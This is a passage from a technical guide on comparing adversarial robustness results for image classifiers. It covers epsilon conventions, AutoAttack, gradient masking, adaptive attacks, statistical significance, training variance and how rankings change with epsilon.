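| 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.031 | 7.905 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

These estimates are for images with decimal pixel values. With 8-bit files, both rounded limits reduce the largest allowed pixel change by one whole step, which would make a 6-point difference on the small network.

The rate at which accuracy falls also changes with ε. Under PGD, the network from Li and colleagues lost about 11 points of accuracy per step of 1/255 between 2/255 and 4/255, but only 0.6 per step between 4/255 and 8/255, because it had little accuracy left to lose. For that network, using 0.031 instead of 8/255 would add less than a tenth of a point to the reported accuracy.

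A gain of 0.6 points is small, and ordinary noise in the figures can be as large, but it can reorder neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Places 65 to 69 on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 infinity-norm table run from 53.42% to 52.84%, a span of 0.58 points. The models in places 66 to 68 all have the 0.031 footnote, and taking 0.6 points off each would drop all three below the model now in 69th place. This problem doesn't affect the top 34 places, since the highest model with the footnote is 35th.

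### Checking ε in released code

Released code can settle most of these questions, because a reader can measure the perturbation directly.

1. Find the line in the evaluation script that calls the attack, and note the norm and ε it passes. If it passes no ε, look up the default, which for PGD in torchattacks is 8/255.
2. Print the dimensions and the lowest and highest values of a batch of images just before the attack. Values from 0 to 1 indicate raw pixels. Values from about −2.1 to 2.6 indicate ImageNet normalisation, in which case the script must convert ε and the clipping limits. The dimensions show whether resizing has already happened.
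3. Run the attack on the batch, convert the original and altered images to the 0-to-1 scale, and multiply the largest absolute difference by 255. For an infinity-norm ε of 8/255, the result should be very close to 8. A result of 7.9 points to 0.031, about 4 to a scale from −1 to 1, and about 2 to a normalisation error. For the 2-norm, compute the norm of the difference for each image and check that none exceeds ε.
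4. Confirm that every altered value is between 0 and 1. If the script saves the images and reloads them, repeat the measurement on the reloaded copies.
5. Look up the training ε in the training script or configuration file, and record it separately.

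## Checking that the attacks were equally strong

Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues at ε = 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 89.48%. They then ran the same search procedure with a different loss, targeting each wrong class in turn, and measured 0.00%. An attack can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it, so the true value is zero, and the first attack scored 89.48% only because it missed adversarial examples that existed. Two papers can therefore use the same norm, ε, pixel scale and test images and still report robust accuracies tens of percentage points apart because their attacks differ in strength.

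Such errors tend to favour new defences, because their developers usually choose the attack for the first test, while other people have had years to test older defences.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to tune an attack by hand for every model. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly after all four.

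Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on that choice. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and may halve it at set checkpoints. In a standard run of 100 steps, these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size wasn't halved at the previous checkpoint and the highest loss found hasn't increased since. After each halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

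The two versions use different losses. One is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one per class. Suppose the scores are 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for two wrong ones, which gives the correct class a probability of 87%. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, the model's labels stay the same, but the wrong classes' probabilities become so small that a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds them to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then also zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

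Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this:

DLR loss = −(correct class's score − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 5 and the other two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged. The loss is zero when the highest wrong score equals the correct one, and positive when the model misclassifies the image. AutoAttack uses a variant that pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class, and runs it for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Those are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

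The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within ε. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, again for nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses only the model's scores and needs no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

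The table gives Croce and Hein's robust accuracy results, in per cent, for four CIFAR-10 defences: the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues, the one by Pang and colleagues, and two others from 2020, by Chan and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. The ε is 8/255 for the first three and 0.031 for the last.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
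|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

For the Mądry network, the three gradient-based attacks agreed to within half a point. On each of the other three defences, at least one attack failed badly. FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao's network, so accuracy under FAB was the same as clean accuracy, 79.28%. The DLR version was the most dependable attack in the study, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the cross-entropy version was up to 89 points behind.

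### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The figure fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, and by more than 30 points for eight of those. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original test took far more compute, with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD attack.

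Errors of this size can reverse a comparison. Wang and Zhang reported 66.9% robust accuracy for one of their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, almost 20 points above the 47.04% reported for the Mądry network. Under AutoAttack, their network's accuracy fell to 26.93%, while the Mądry network's fell only to 44.04%. The norm, ε and dataset all matched, so a reader who checked only those would have chosen the network that did worse under AutoAttack.

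These results are dated, because AutoAttack is now the standard test. Similar gaps can still appear when a paper reports only PGD, or when someone copies a number from before 2020 into a table of newer results.

### Gradient masking

Many of the large falls came from defences that mask gradients, meaning that an attacker can no longer use the gradient to tell which changes would cause an error. The adversarial examples still exist, but PGD can't find them. Causes of masking include overconfident scores and the rounding and randomness that RobustBench excludes.

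Xiao's k-Winners-Take-All network masks gradients by design. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby.

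Square Attack did better than the other three attacks on this network because it doesn't depend on the gradient. Croce and colleagues therefore ran it with 30 random restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack had exposed most of the error in the reported 52.4%, but its own figure was still more than twice the result of this simple extra test.

After this case, AutoAttack was changed to show a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result. RobustBench marks such entries as potentially unreliable.

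A reader can look for several signs of masking in a paper's own results:

- A black-box attack succeeds where white-box attacks fail. White-box attacks should do at least as well, so this suggests that the gradients are misleading.
- Robust accuracy falls slowly as ε grows and stays above zero even at ε = 1. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, an infinity-norm limit of 1 lets the attacker replace the image with any other image, so a working attack should always succeed.
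- Adversarial examples made on a similar, undefended model fool the defended model more often than examples made on the defended model itself.

None of these signs proves masking, and a defence can mask gradients without showing any of them in the few tests a paper includes.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. Two standard methods handle the most common obstacles. If part of the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the real defence to get the output but compute the gradient through a smooth substitute, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If the defence rounds the pixels, for example, the substitute can be a function that leaves the image unchanged. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, which is called Expectation over Transformation.

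Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Almost all of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence, in most cases to that of a baseline model without the defence. They contacted all the developers, and every team acknowledged that the attacks worked except one that didn't reply to their first message.

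Their attacks were generally simpler than the ones in the original papers and needed no new techniques. Several mistakes recurred. Some developers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor measure of the attack's success, so even finding the highest loss could have missed an adversarial example. Some had combined their defence with adversarial training but trained against a weak attack, which left the combination less robust than adversarial training alone.

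Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so one can't infer that all published defences fail. But they did not pick them by whether their attacks worked, and all thirteen failed, which is a poor record for papers that had passed review at these conferences. The words "we evaluated against an adaptive attack" should therefore reassure a reader only if the paper describes the attack and explains why it ought to get past this defence.

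Tramèr and colleagues also argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. If so, no fixed test can guarantee that two defences have faced equally strong attacks. Running AutoAttack on both applies the same procedure, but that procedure may suit one defence much better than the other.

### Later defences that mislead AutoAttack

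In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-denoising network in front of an existing classifier and trained only the small network, at a tiny learning rate, for at most one pass through the data. The small network hardly changed the images. Yet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a classifier previously trained against attacks of 2/255, AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.4%.

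Square Attack lowered the accuracy to 41.0%, so that is the robust accuracy AutoAttack reports. Boytsov and colleagues showed that the true robust accuracy is at most 15.2% by making adversarial examples on the classifier alone and feeding them to the combined model. The combined model is deterministic and fully differentiable, so it appears to meet all three of RobustBench's restrictions. It would at least have triggered the warning about Square Attack, since that attack lowered accuracy by about 51 points more than the others.

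They then built an ensemble that picks one of three such models at random each time it receives an image. Square Attack now had little effect, because the scores changed from one query to the next. A version of AutoAttack adapted to random models left 90.8% accuracy, while the attack through the plain classifiers left 18.2%. These figures come from 500 test images, and their margins of a few points are small beside the 73-point gap. RobustBench doesn't accept random models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one and publish the result. Boytsov and colleagues overlooked the problem themselves at first, and they describe the software's warning about random models as easy to miss.

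A newer defence shows that such comparisons can be hard even when the developer is careful. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces a classifier's last layer with one that compares the image's features with typical features for each class. The new layer calculates some of those typical features from the other images in the same batch, using the original classifier's labels. A small perturbation can flip a label and abruptly change the calculated features, so Wang warns that standard gradient attacks would give a false sense of security.

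The replacement test attacks two substitutes, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, and tries the resulting images on the real model. It then runs Square Attack directly on the real model. The 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 76.4% on CIFAR-10 with the new layer and 74.1% without it.

That would beat all the figures on the RobustBench leaderboard, but it isn't directly comparable with them. The attacks on the stand-ins may miss examples that an attack on the full defence would find. And because the model's label for one image can depend on the rest of the batch, its robust accuracy may depend on how the tester groups the images. The 2.3-point gain is interesting, but independent researchers would need to attack the defence before anyone could rank it.

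### Ordinary differences between protocols

Most mismatches come from fewer steps, fewer restarts or a missing component, and they usually shift the figure by a few points or less. Wang, for instance, cut AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40, left out FAB and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computation. The results were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. Wang tested the original models in the same way, so this difference doesn't affect comparisons within the paper. It would matter if someone copied one of the figures into a table of full AutoAttack results.

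The table lists several such gaps, including the one-point difference that Bartoldson and colleagues reported. All are for the infinity-norm except the last.

| Weaker test | Stronger test | Models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with 40 steps, no FAB | Full AutoAttack | Those re-tested by Wang | About 0.5 |
| 40-step PGD | Full AutoAttack | Bartoldson and colleagues' models | About 1 |
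| 50-step PGD | Auto-PGD with both losses | One small CIFAR-10 network | 2.4 |
| Best fixed-step PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Average of 43 models | 6.3 |
| AutoAttack, 2-norm | Larger set of attacks | Average of 13 models | 1.5 |

The 6.3-point average is high partly because the 43 models include defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack is harder to improve on for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Three leading CIFAR-10 models from 2020 and 2021 lost between 0.01 and 0.06 points of robust accuracy when their developers added a further attack to AutoAttack.

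The last row comes from Scionis and colleagues, who built their tests from a pool of seven attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. They measured effort by the number of forward and backward passes through the model. One ImageNet model had a 2-norm robust accuracy of 20.3% at ε = 3.0 under AutoAttack, which used about 2,200 passes per image. Their tests lowered it to 16.8% with a budget of 4,000 passes and to 15.5% with 12,000, which means that nearly a quarter of the images AutoAttack had counted as robust were not.

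In the infinity-norm, the new attacks made almost no difference. AutoAttack's figures averaged 0.2 points lower across the same 13 models, and the two results for the ImageNet model above were 53.9% and 54.1%.

One possible explanation is that the ImageNet models were trained for the infinity-norm and then tested in the 2-norm. The study also included four CIFAR-10 networks trained for the 2-norm, and their 2-norm figures changed by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack seems least reliable when someone tests a model in a norm it wasn't trained for. The RobustBench leaderboards mostly avoid this, but papers that test one model in several norms don't.

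The larger set isn't stronger in every respect. All of its attacks use gradients, so it can't fairly test defences that mask them, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. It would be a poor choice for testing Xiao's network, for example.

### How well MeanSparse has been tested

For MeanSparse, the addition with the highest AutoAttack figures on the four leaderboards, the choice of attack decides the ranking. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, insert an extra operation before the activation functions of a trained network. The operation replaces an internal value with its average over the training data if the value is within a set number of standard deviations, α, of that average. Small changes within that range don't affect the operation's output, so the gradient there is zero, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients.

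They therefore designed an adaptive attack, a 50-step PGD attack with a penalty for changing the values that MeanSparse would flatten. The penalty steers the search towards changes that MeanSparse would not remove. They ran the attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 against a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the record model. The table compares the results with those of unadapted Auto-PGD, which they ran on the same network in a separate experiment.

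| Network | 50-step PGD | Adaptive PGD | Auto-PGD, not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.56% | 51.56% | 49.12% |
| With MeanSparse, α = 0.20 | 53.89% | 53.56% | 50.37% |
| With MeanSparse, α = 0.35 | 55.50% | 55.26% | 51.36% |

The last column undermines Amini and colleagues' conclusion that MeanSparse gives a clear improvement even against an attacker who knows about it. With α = 0.20, the model classified 53.56% of the images correctly under their adaptive attack, but only 50.37% under a standard attack. An adaptive attack that is three points weaker than the standard one can't show whether a gain of two points is real. Adding the same penalty to Auto-PGD, or using a substitute gradient as in BPDA, would have been a harder test.

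Their results with Square Attack are somewhat better evidence, because that attack doesn't use gradients. Robust accuracy rose from 57.37% to 60.30% with α = 0.20. However, Auto-PGD shows that both figures are at least eight points too high, so they too are weak evidence for or against a gain of a point or two.

RobustBench's figure for the record CIFAR-10 model comes from another adapted attack, which eliminated the apparent gain over the original model. That doesn't prove that MeanSparse made the model worse, since both figures are upper bounds and the original model's figure comes from AutoAttack alone. The same caution applies to the paper's other records (44.78% on CIFAR-100, 62.12% on ImageNet and 87.28% for the 2-norm on CIFAR-10), which are also AutoAttack figures for models that mask gradients.

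### Using proofs to limit the uncertainty

Because certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, it limits how far any later attack can lower a measured figure. For example, Croce and Hein's study includes a 2020 MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at an infinity-norm ε of 0.3. Its developers had reported 96.38% under their own attack, and AutoAttack gave 93.96%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%. The developers' figure was at least 2.4 points too high, and no future attack can lower AutoAttack's figure by more than 0.64 points.

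Few comparisons offer such a narrow range. Most networks at the top of the leaderboards have no useful certificate, so a new attack could in principle lower their robustness figures by a lot. Confidence in these networks depends on how many capable people have tried and failed to break them.

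## Deciding whether a higher figure means a better method

Even if two papers use the same norm, ε, test images and attack, the method with the higher robust accuracy may not be better. The gap could come from chance, a larger network or more training data.

### Chance in the choice of test images

A test set is a sample of the images a model might face, and a different sample would give a slightly different figure. Each test image scores 1 if the model withstands the attack and 0 if it doesn't. If the true share for images of this kind is p, one image's score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average over n independently drawn images has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured share and p:

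standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a robust accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.21/1,000), or about 1.4 points, with 1,000 images and 0.46 points with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. About 95% of samples give a figure within two standard errors of the true value, so a result of 70% on 1,000 images is compatible with true values from about 67% to 73%.

On RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images, the standard error is about 0.7 points, and the top two models are only six images apart.

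If two models faced separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 2 points. Papers normally test both on the same images, though, and an image that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. This shared difficulty moves both figures in the same direction and largely cancels out of the gap. A paired test takes advantage of that by looking only at the images on which the models differ. Here are invented results for 1,000 images:

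| | B withstands the attack | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A withstands the attack | 665 | 35 |
| A fails | 15 | 285 |

Model A's robust accuracy is 70% and model B's is 68%, measured on the same images. Their results differ on only 50 images, and A is correct under attack on 35 of those. If the models were equally robust, each of the 50 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would happen about 0.7% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The standard error of the gap is only 0.7 points because the comparison is paired. With separate samples, a gap of 2 points would be unremarkable.

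The same two percentages would also result if A alone withstood the attack on 150 images and B alone on 130. The gap would still be 2 points, but equally robust models would produce a split that uneven about a quarter of the time. A reader therefore needs the result for each image, which usually means running the released models.

Images that are hard for one real model seem to be hard for others too. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compared 16 adversarially trained models on 500 images under AutoAttack. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement, so paired tests should be much more sensitive than unpaired ones.

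### Chance in training

A paired test compares two finished networks. It can't show whether the same training method would score higher again if both networks were retrained, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Picard (2021) observed in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* that computer-vision papers commonly report a single run.

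Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Clean accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test images in half. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their seeds gave them little real advantage. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

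That reassuring result applies to clean accuracy after ordinary training. Jordan found much larger real differences between runs when training was unstable or when the test images were of a different kind from the training images. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark.

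With some adversarial training methods, robust accuracy varies widely from run to run. Fast adversarial training saves computation by using a one-step attack during training instead of the usual ten or so steps. Its characteristic failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still withstands the one-step attack. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) ran 21 training methods three times each on the same type of network. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 0.08 to 25.27 points. The least stable method averaged 32.46%, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. A single run could therefore have made that method look much better or much worse than its average.

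### A close result from 2026

Pan's paper proposes a fast method with a guard against catastrophic overfitting. During training, the guard keeps a running average of the network's weights, and it resets the weights to that average if robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value.

Four CIFAR-10 runs at 8/255 gave 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61% and 50.60%, for a mean of 50.45% and a standard deviation of 0.20 points. Pan followed the FastAT protocol but copied the figures for rival methods from the benchmark, which ran each method three times, rather than rerunning them. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

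| Rival method | Robust accuracy | Pan's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIET (fast) | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| NuAT (fast) | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.73 |
| PGD training with weight averaging (multi-step) | 50.49 ± 0.15 | −0.04 | −0.38 to 0.30 |

The figure after ± describes the spread of single runs. The standard error of a mean is that figure divided by the square root of the number of runs, so it is 0.10 for Pan's method and 0.09 for LIET. The standard error of the gap between them is √(0.10² + 0.09²), or 0.13 points. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends about 2.6 standard errors each way instead of two (Welch's t-test). This interval accounts for chance in training but not for the choice of test images, which all the runs share.

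These results suggest that Pan's method is at least as good as the best published fast methods on this network, and probably slightly better than LIET. Its lead over NuAT could be due to chance. The multi-step method did equally well but took about twice as long to train.

The guard never acted in three of the four runs, and two runs without it that did not collapse averaged 50.67%. The lead is therefore not evidence that the guard improves robust accuracy in a normal run, and any advantage over LIET comes from the rest of the training method.

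The guard is meant to prevent collapse, and without it two of four runs ended below 8%. None of the four guarded runs collapsed, but a method that collapsed 53% of the time would still produce four runs without a collapse about once in twenty tries. A more convincing test ran one seed twice, with identical training up to epoch 18. With the threshold at 8 points, the guard acted in time and the run finished at 50.61%. With the threshold at 10, it acted one epoch later and the run finished at 7.94%.

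The methods also had unequal resources. A run of Pan's method took 1.05 hours, while the strongest competing fast methods took 0.7 to 0.8. Pan also chose the weights of the loss terms through small searches and reported the trial results as AutoAttack scores. If Pan used test images to choose the weights, the reported lead is slightly too large.

Copying the rivals' figures adds another uncertainty, since results for nominally the same baseline can differ between papers. For standard PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao report 44.33% under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.28%, but *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.74%. That last figure is more than 2.4 points above the other two, a gap more than five times Pan and Yao's lead over LIET. The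 gap is also much larger than the 0.22-point lead of *Robust Alignment*'s own method over its closest rival on ResNet-18 (47.94% against 47.72%), a lead that is well within chance for three runs each.

Pan followed the benchmark's settings closely and co-wrote both the benchmark and the LIET paper, so a discrepancy of that size is unlikely here. Still, rerunning LIET a few times would have taken only a few hours and removed most of the doubt.

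### Network, data and training extras

Many gaps are too large to be chance but still don't show that a new training method is better. Pan and Yao found that averaging the weights during training raised the figure for PGD training from 44.33% to 50.49%. If a paper uses weight averaging for its own method but not for the baseline, the new method may start with a six-point advantage.

Extra data can matter even more. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reproduces the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of the time, on which one research group's two entries with the same architecture had robust accuracies of 57.14% without external data and 65.87% with it. The choice of extra images also matters. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers sorted six million synthetic images into ten equal groups by how closely they resembled real ones, then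 trained a network on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training images. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between groups.

Pan and Yao also worry that very large synthetic datasets may blur the boundary between training and test images. If so, a model's measured advantage might shrink on genuinely new images.

Changes to the architecture can have smaller effects. Bartoldson and colleagues mention one that raised the 2023 CIFAR-10 record from 70.69% to 71.07%. Gonçalves and colleagues add a small module that rescales a network's internal values, and report a rise from 44.28% to 47.28% for a ResNet-18. The module adds only 2.4% more parameters, so the extra size probably doesn't explain the gain. The main tables give no measure of spread, but a 3-point gain would be large for chance variation in ordinary PGD training.

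The paper's own tests make it less clear why the module helps. With the module switched off after training, robust accuracy was still 46.72%, so most of the gain came from the training, which included two new loss terms. The module also widened the gap between accuracy under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack from about 5 points to 11. This could mean that the module makes gradient attacks less effective, and an adaptive attack would be a useful check.

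### Model size and training compute

Bartoldson and colleagues trained over 200 combinations of network and dataset to find out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the two. They fitted this formula to the loss on the test set:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E is what remains when both are unlimited. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With high-quality images, the best way to use more computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

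By this formula, the 2023 record model, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters, which reached 71.59%. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a network 3.4 times smaller can process about 3.4 times as many images with the same computation.

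The comparison controls for total compute, which few papers do, and it supports the claim that the earlier model used its compute inefficiently. It doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller network was also trained on more synthetic images, from different generators. The lead is 90 test images out of 10,000, or about 1.4 standard errors if one ignores that both models were tested on the same images, so per-image results or repeat runs would make it more convincing.

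Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, at 73.71%, used a larger network and more computation. It trained on 500 million synthetic samples, about 300 million of them unique. Its 3-point lead over the 2023 record is almost five standard errors even without pairing, so the network is very probably more robust at this norm and ε. But the team followed the earlier team's adversarial training procedure, including its loss function, so the gain is evidence for their choice of scale and data rather than for a new training algorithm.

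The formula predicts that accuracy would level off near 90% even with more scale, close to human accuracy in a small study in the same paper.

### Choosing the winner on test data

A developer saves many versions of a network, called checkpoints, during training and must choose one to report. The choice matters because robustness to new images can drop sharply late in adversarial training. If the developer picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test images, the reported figure also reflects any luck that checkpoint had on those images.

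Suppose ten independent runs are equally good, and their test figures have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best of the ten will on average be about 0.3 points above the mean. Checkpoints from a single run resemble one another, so choosing the best of them usually raises the figure less. In Jordan's experiment, an extreme case, the luckiest of 60,000 runs exceeded 95% clean accuracy, more than half a point above average, but was expected to do almost no better than the average run on new images.

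Pan and Yao avoided choosing a checkpoint on test images by setting aside 1,000 training images for that purpose. With so few images the choice is noisy, but the noise doesn't bias test accuracy upward. Bartoldson and colleagues chose learning rates and batch sizes by accuracy on attacked test images. This may have raised their figures a little, but is very unlikely to explain a 3-point gain.

### Claims about models and claims about methods

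Saying that one model is more robust than another is a claim about two finished networks. Someone choosing a model to use may not care whether its advantage comes from a better loss function or 500 million extra images. More controls are needed to show that a method is better, because that claim is about what would happen if other people used it.

| Claim | What must be the same | How to allow for chance |
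|---|---|---|
| This model is more robust | Norm, ε, test images and strength of attack | A paired test, on images that played no part in training or selection |
| This training method is better | All of the above, plus architecture, data, training compute, tuning effort and extras such as weight averaging | Several runs of every method, preferably in the same code |
| This component causes the gain | Everything except the component | Several runs with and without it, using the same seeds where possible |

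RobustBench is designed to compare models, and it lets developers choose their own network and data. The FastAT benchmark is better for comparing methods, but its CIFAR-10 tests all use a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters and no extra data. A method that wins there by half a point might have no advantage on a network many times larger trained with hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

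## How the ranking of models changes with epsilon

Even in a well-controlled comparison, the model that is more robust at 8/255 may be less robust at 2/255 or 16/255, because the two models' robust accuracy can fall at very different rates as ε grows.

### Robustness curves

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting a model's robustness against ε instead of picking one value. Their curve shows the error rate, which rises from the clean error as ε grows. Other papers plot robust accuracy, which is one minus this error rate. They also define a margin curve, which counts the images for which some perturbation within ε changes the model's prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong. Every margin curve starts at zero, so margin curves don't show differences in clean accuracy between models.

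The table gives invented minimal distances in the infinity norm for two models on the same ten images, in steps of 1/255. Model A's distances are the ones from the earlier example.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 30 |
| Model B | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Counting the distances above each ε gives points on the two curves.

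| ε | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 10% | 0% |

Model A has the higher clean accuracy. B leads from 3/255 until just below 11/255, except for a tie from 5/255 until just below 6/255, and A leads again from 11/255. B does well at 8/255 because seven of its distances are just above that limit, between 9/255 and 13/255. A's distances are more spread out, so it misclassifies some images at small epsilons but still classifies a few correctly at much larger ones. A paper that tested only at 8/255 would report B ahead by 20 points.

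### Any pattern of reversals is possible

Testing at several values of ε helps, but the order can still differ at the values in between. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of positive ε values with no value in common, there is some data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every ε in the first set and the other has the lower error at every ε in the second.

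In the proof, the data lie on a number line and each classifier has its own group of vulnerable points. In a small version with seven points, two points at −7.5 and two at −5.5 belong to class 0, while one at 4.5 and two at 6.5 belong to class 1. Classifier 1 has its boundary at −4 and classifier 2 at 4, and both label all seven points correctly.

An attacker who can move a point by at most 4 can fool classifier 1 only on class 0, because the class 1 points are at least 8.5 from its boundary. Similarly, the attacker can fool classifier 2 only on class 1. One can therefore choose the distances from the class 0 points to classifier 1's boundary independently of the distances from the class 1 points to classifier 2's boundary, and set them so that the classifier with more errors alternates as epsilon increases.

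| ε | Errors of classifier 1 | Errors of classifier 2 | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Classifier 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Classifier 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Classifier 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Classifier 2 |

Moving the boundaries further apart and adding more pairs of points extends the pattern to as many reversals as one likes.

The theorem applies to data constructed for the proof, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. Robust accuracy never rises with ε, so a large enough gap between two models rules out a reversal over some range of ε, but most published gaps are too small for that.

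### Reversals in trained networks

Risse and colleagues also found reversals in real networks. They tested five small CIFAR-10 classifiers on the full test set. All five had the same architecture, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The table gives their infinity-norm error rates in per cent.

| ε | Standard training | Adversarial training | Provable-bound training | Maximum margin plus adversarial training | Maximum margin for several norms |
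|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60 | 38 | 43 | 42 | 54 |
| 4/255 | 99 | 68 | 57 | 63 | 74 |
| 8/255 | 100 | 92 | 73 | 84 | 91 |

The two maximum-margin methods add a term to the loss that pushes the model's decision boundaries away from the training images. Adversarial training ranks first of the five at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. The drop to fourth depends on a one-point difference between rounded figures, so it may not mean much. The reversal between adversarial training and provable-bound training is much clearer, since adversarial training is 5 points better at 1/255 and 19 points worse at 8/255. All three values of ε are within the range CIFAR-10 papers typically use.

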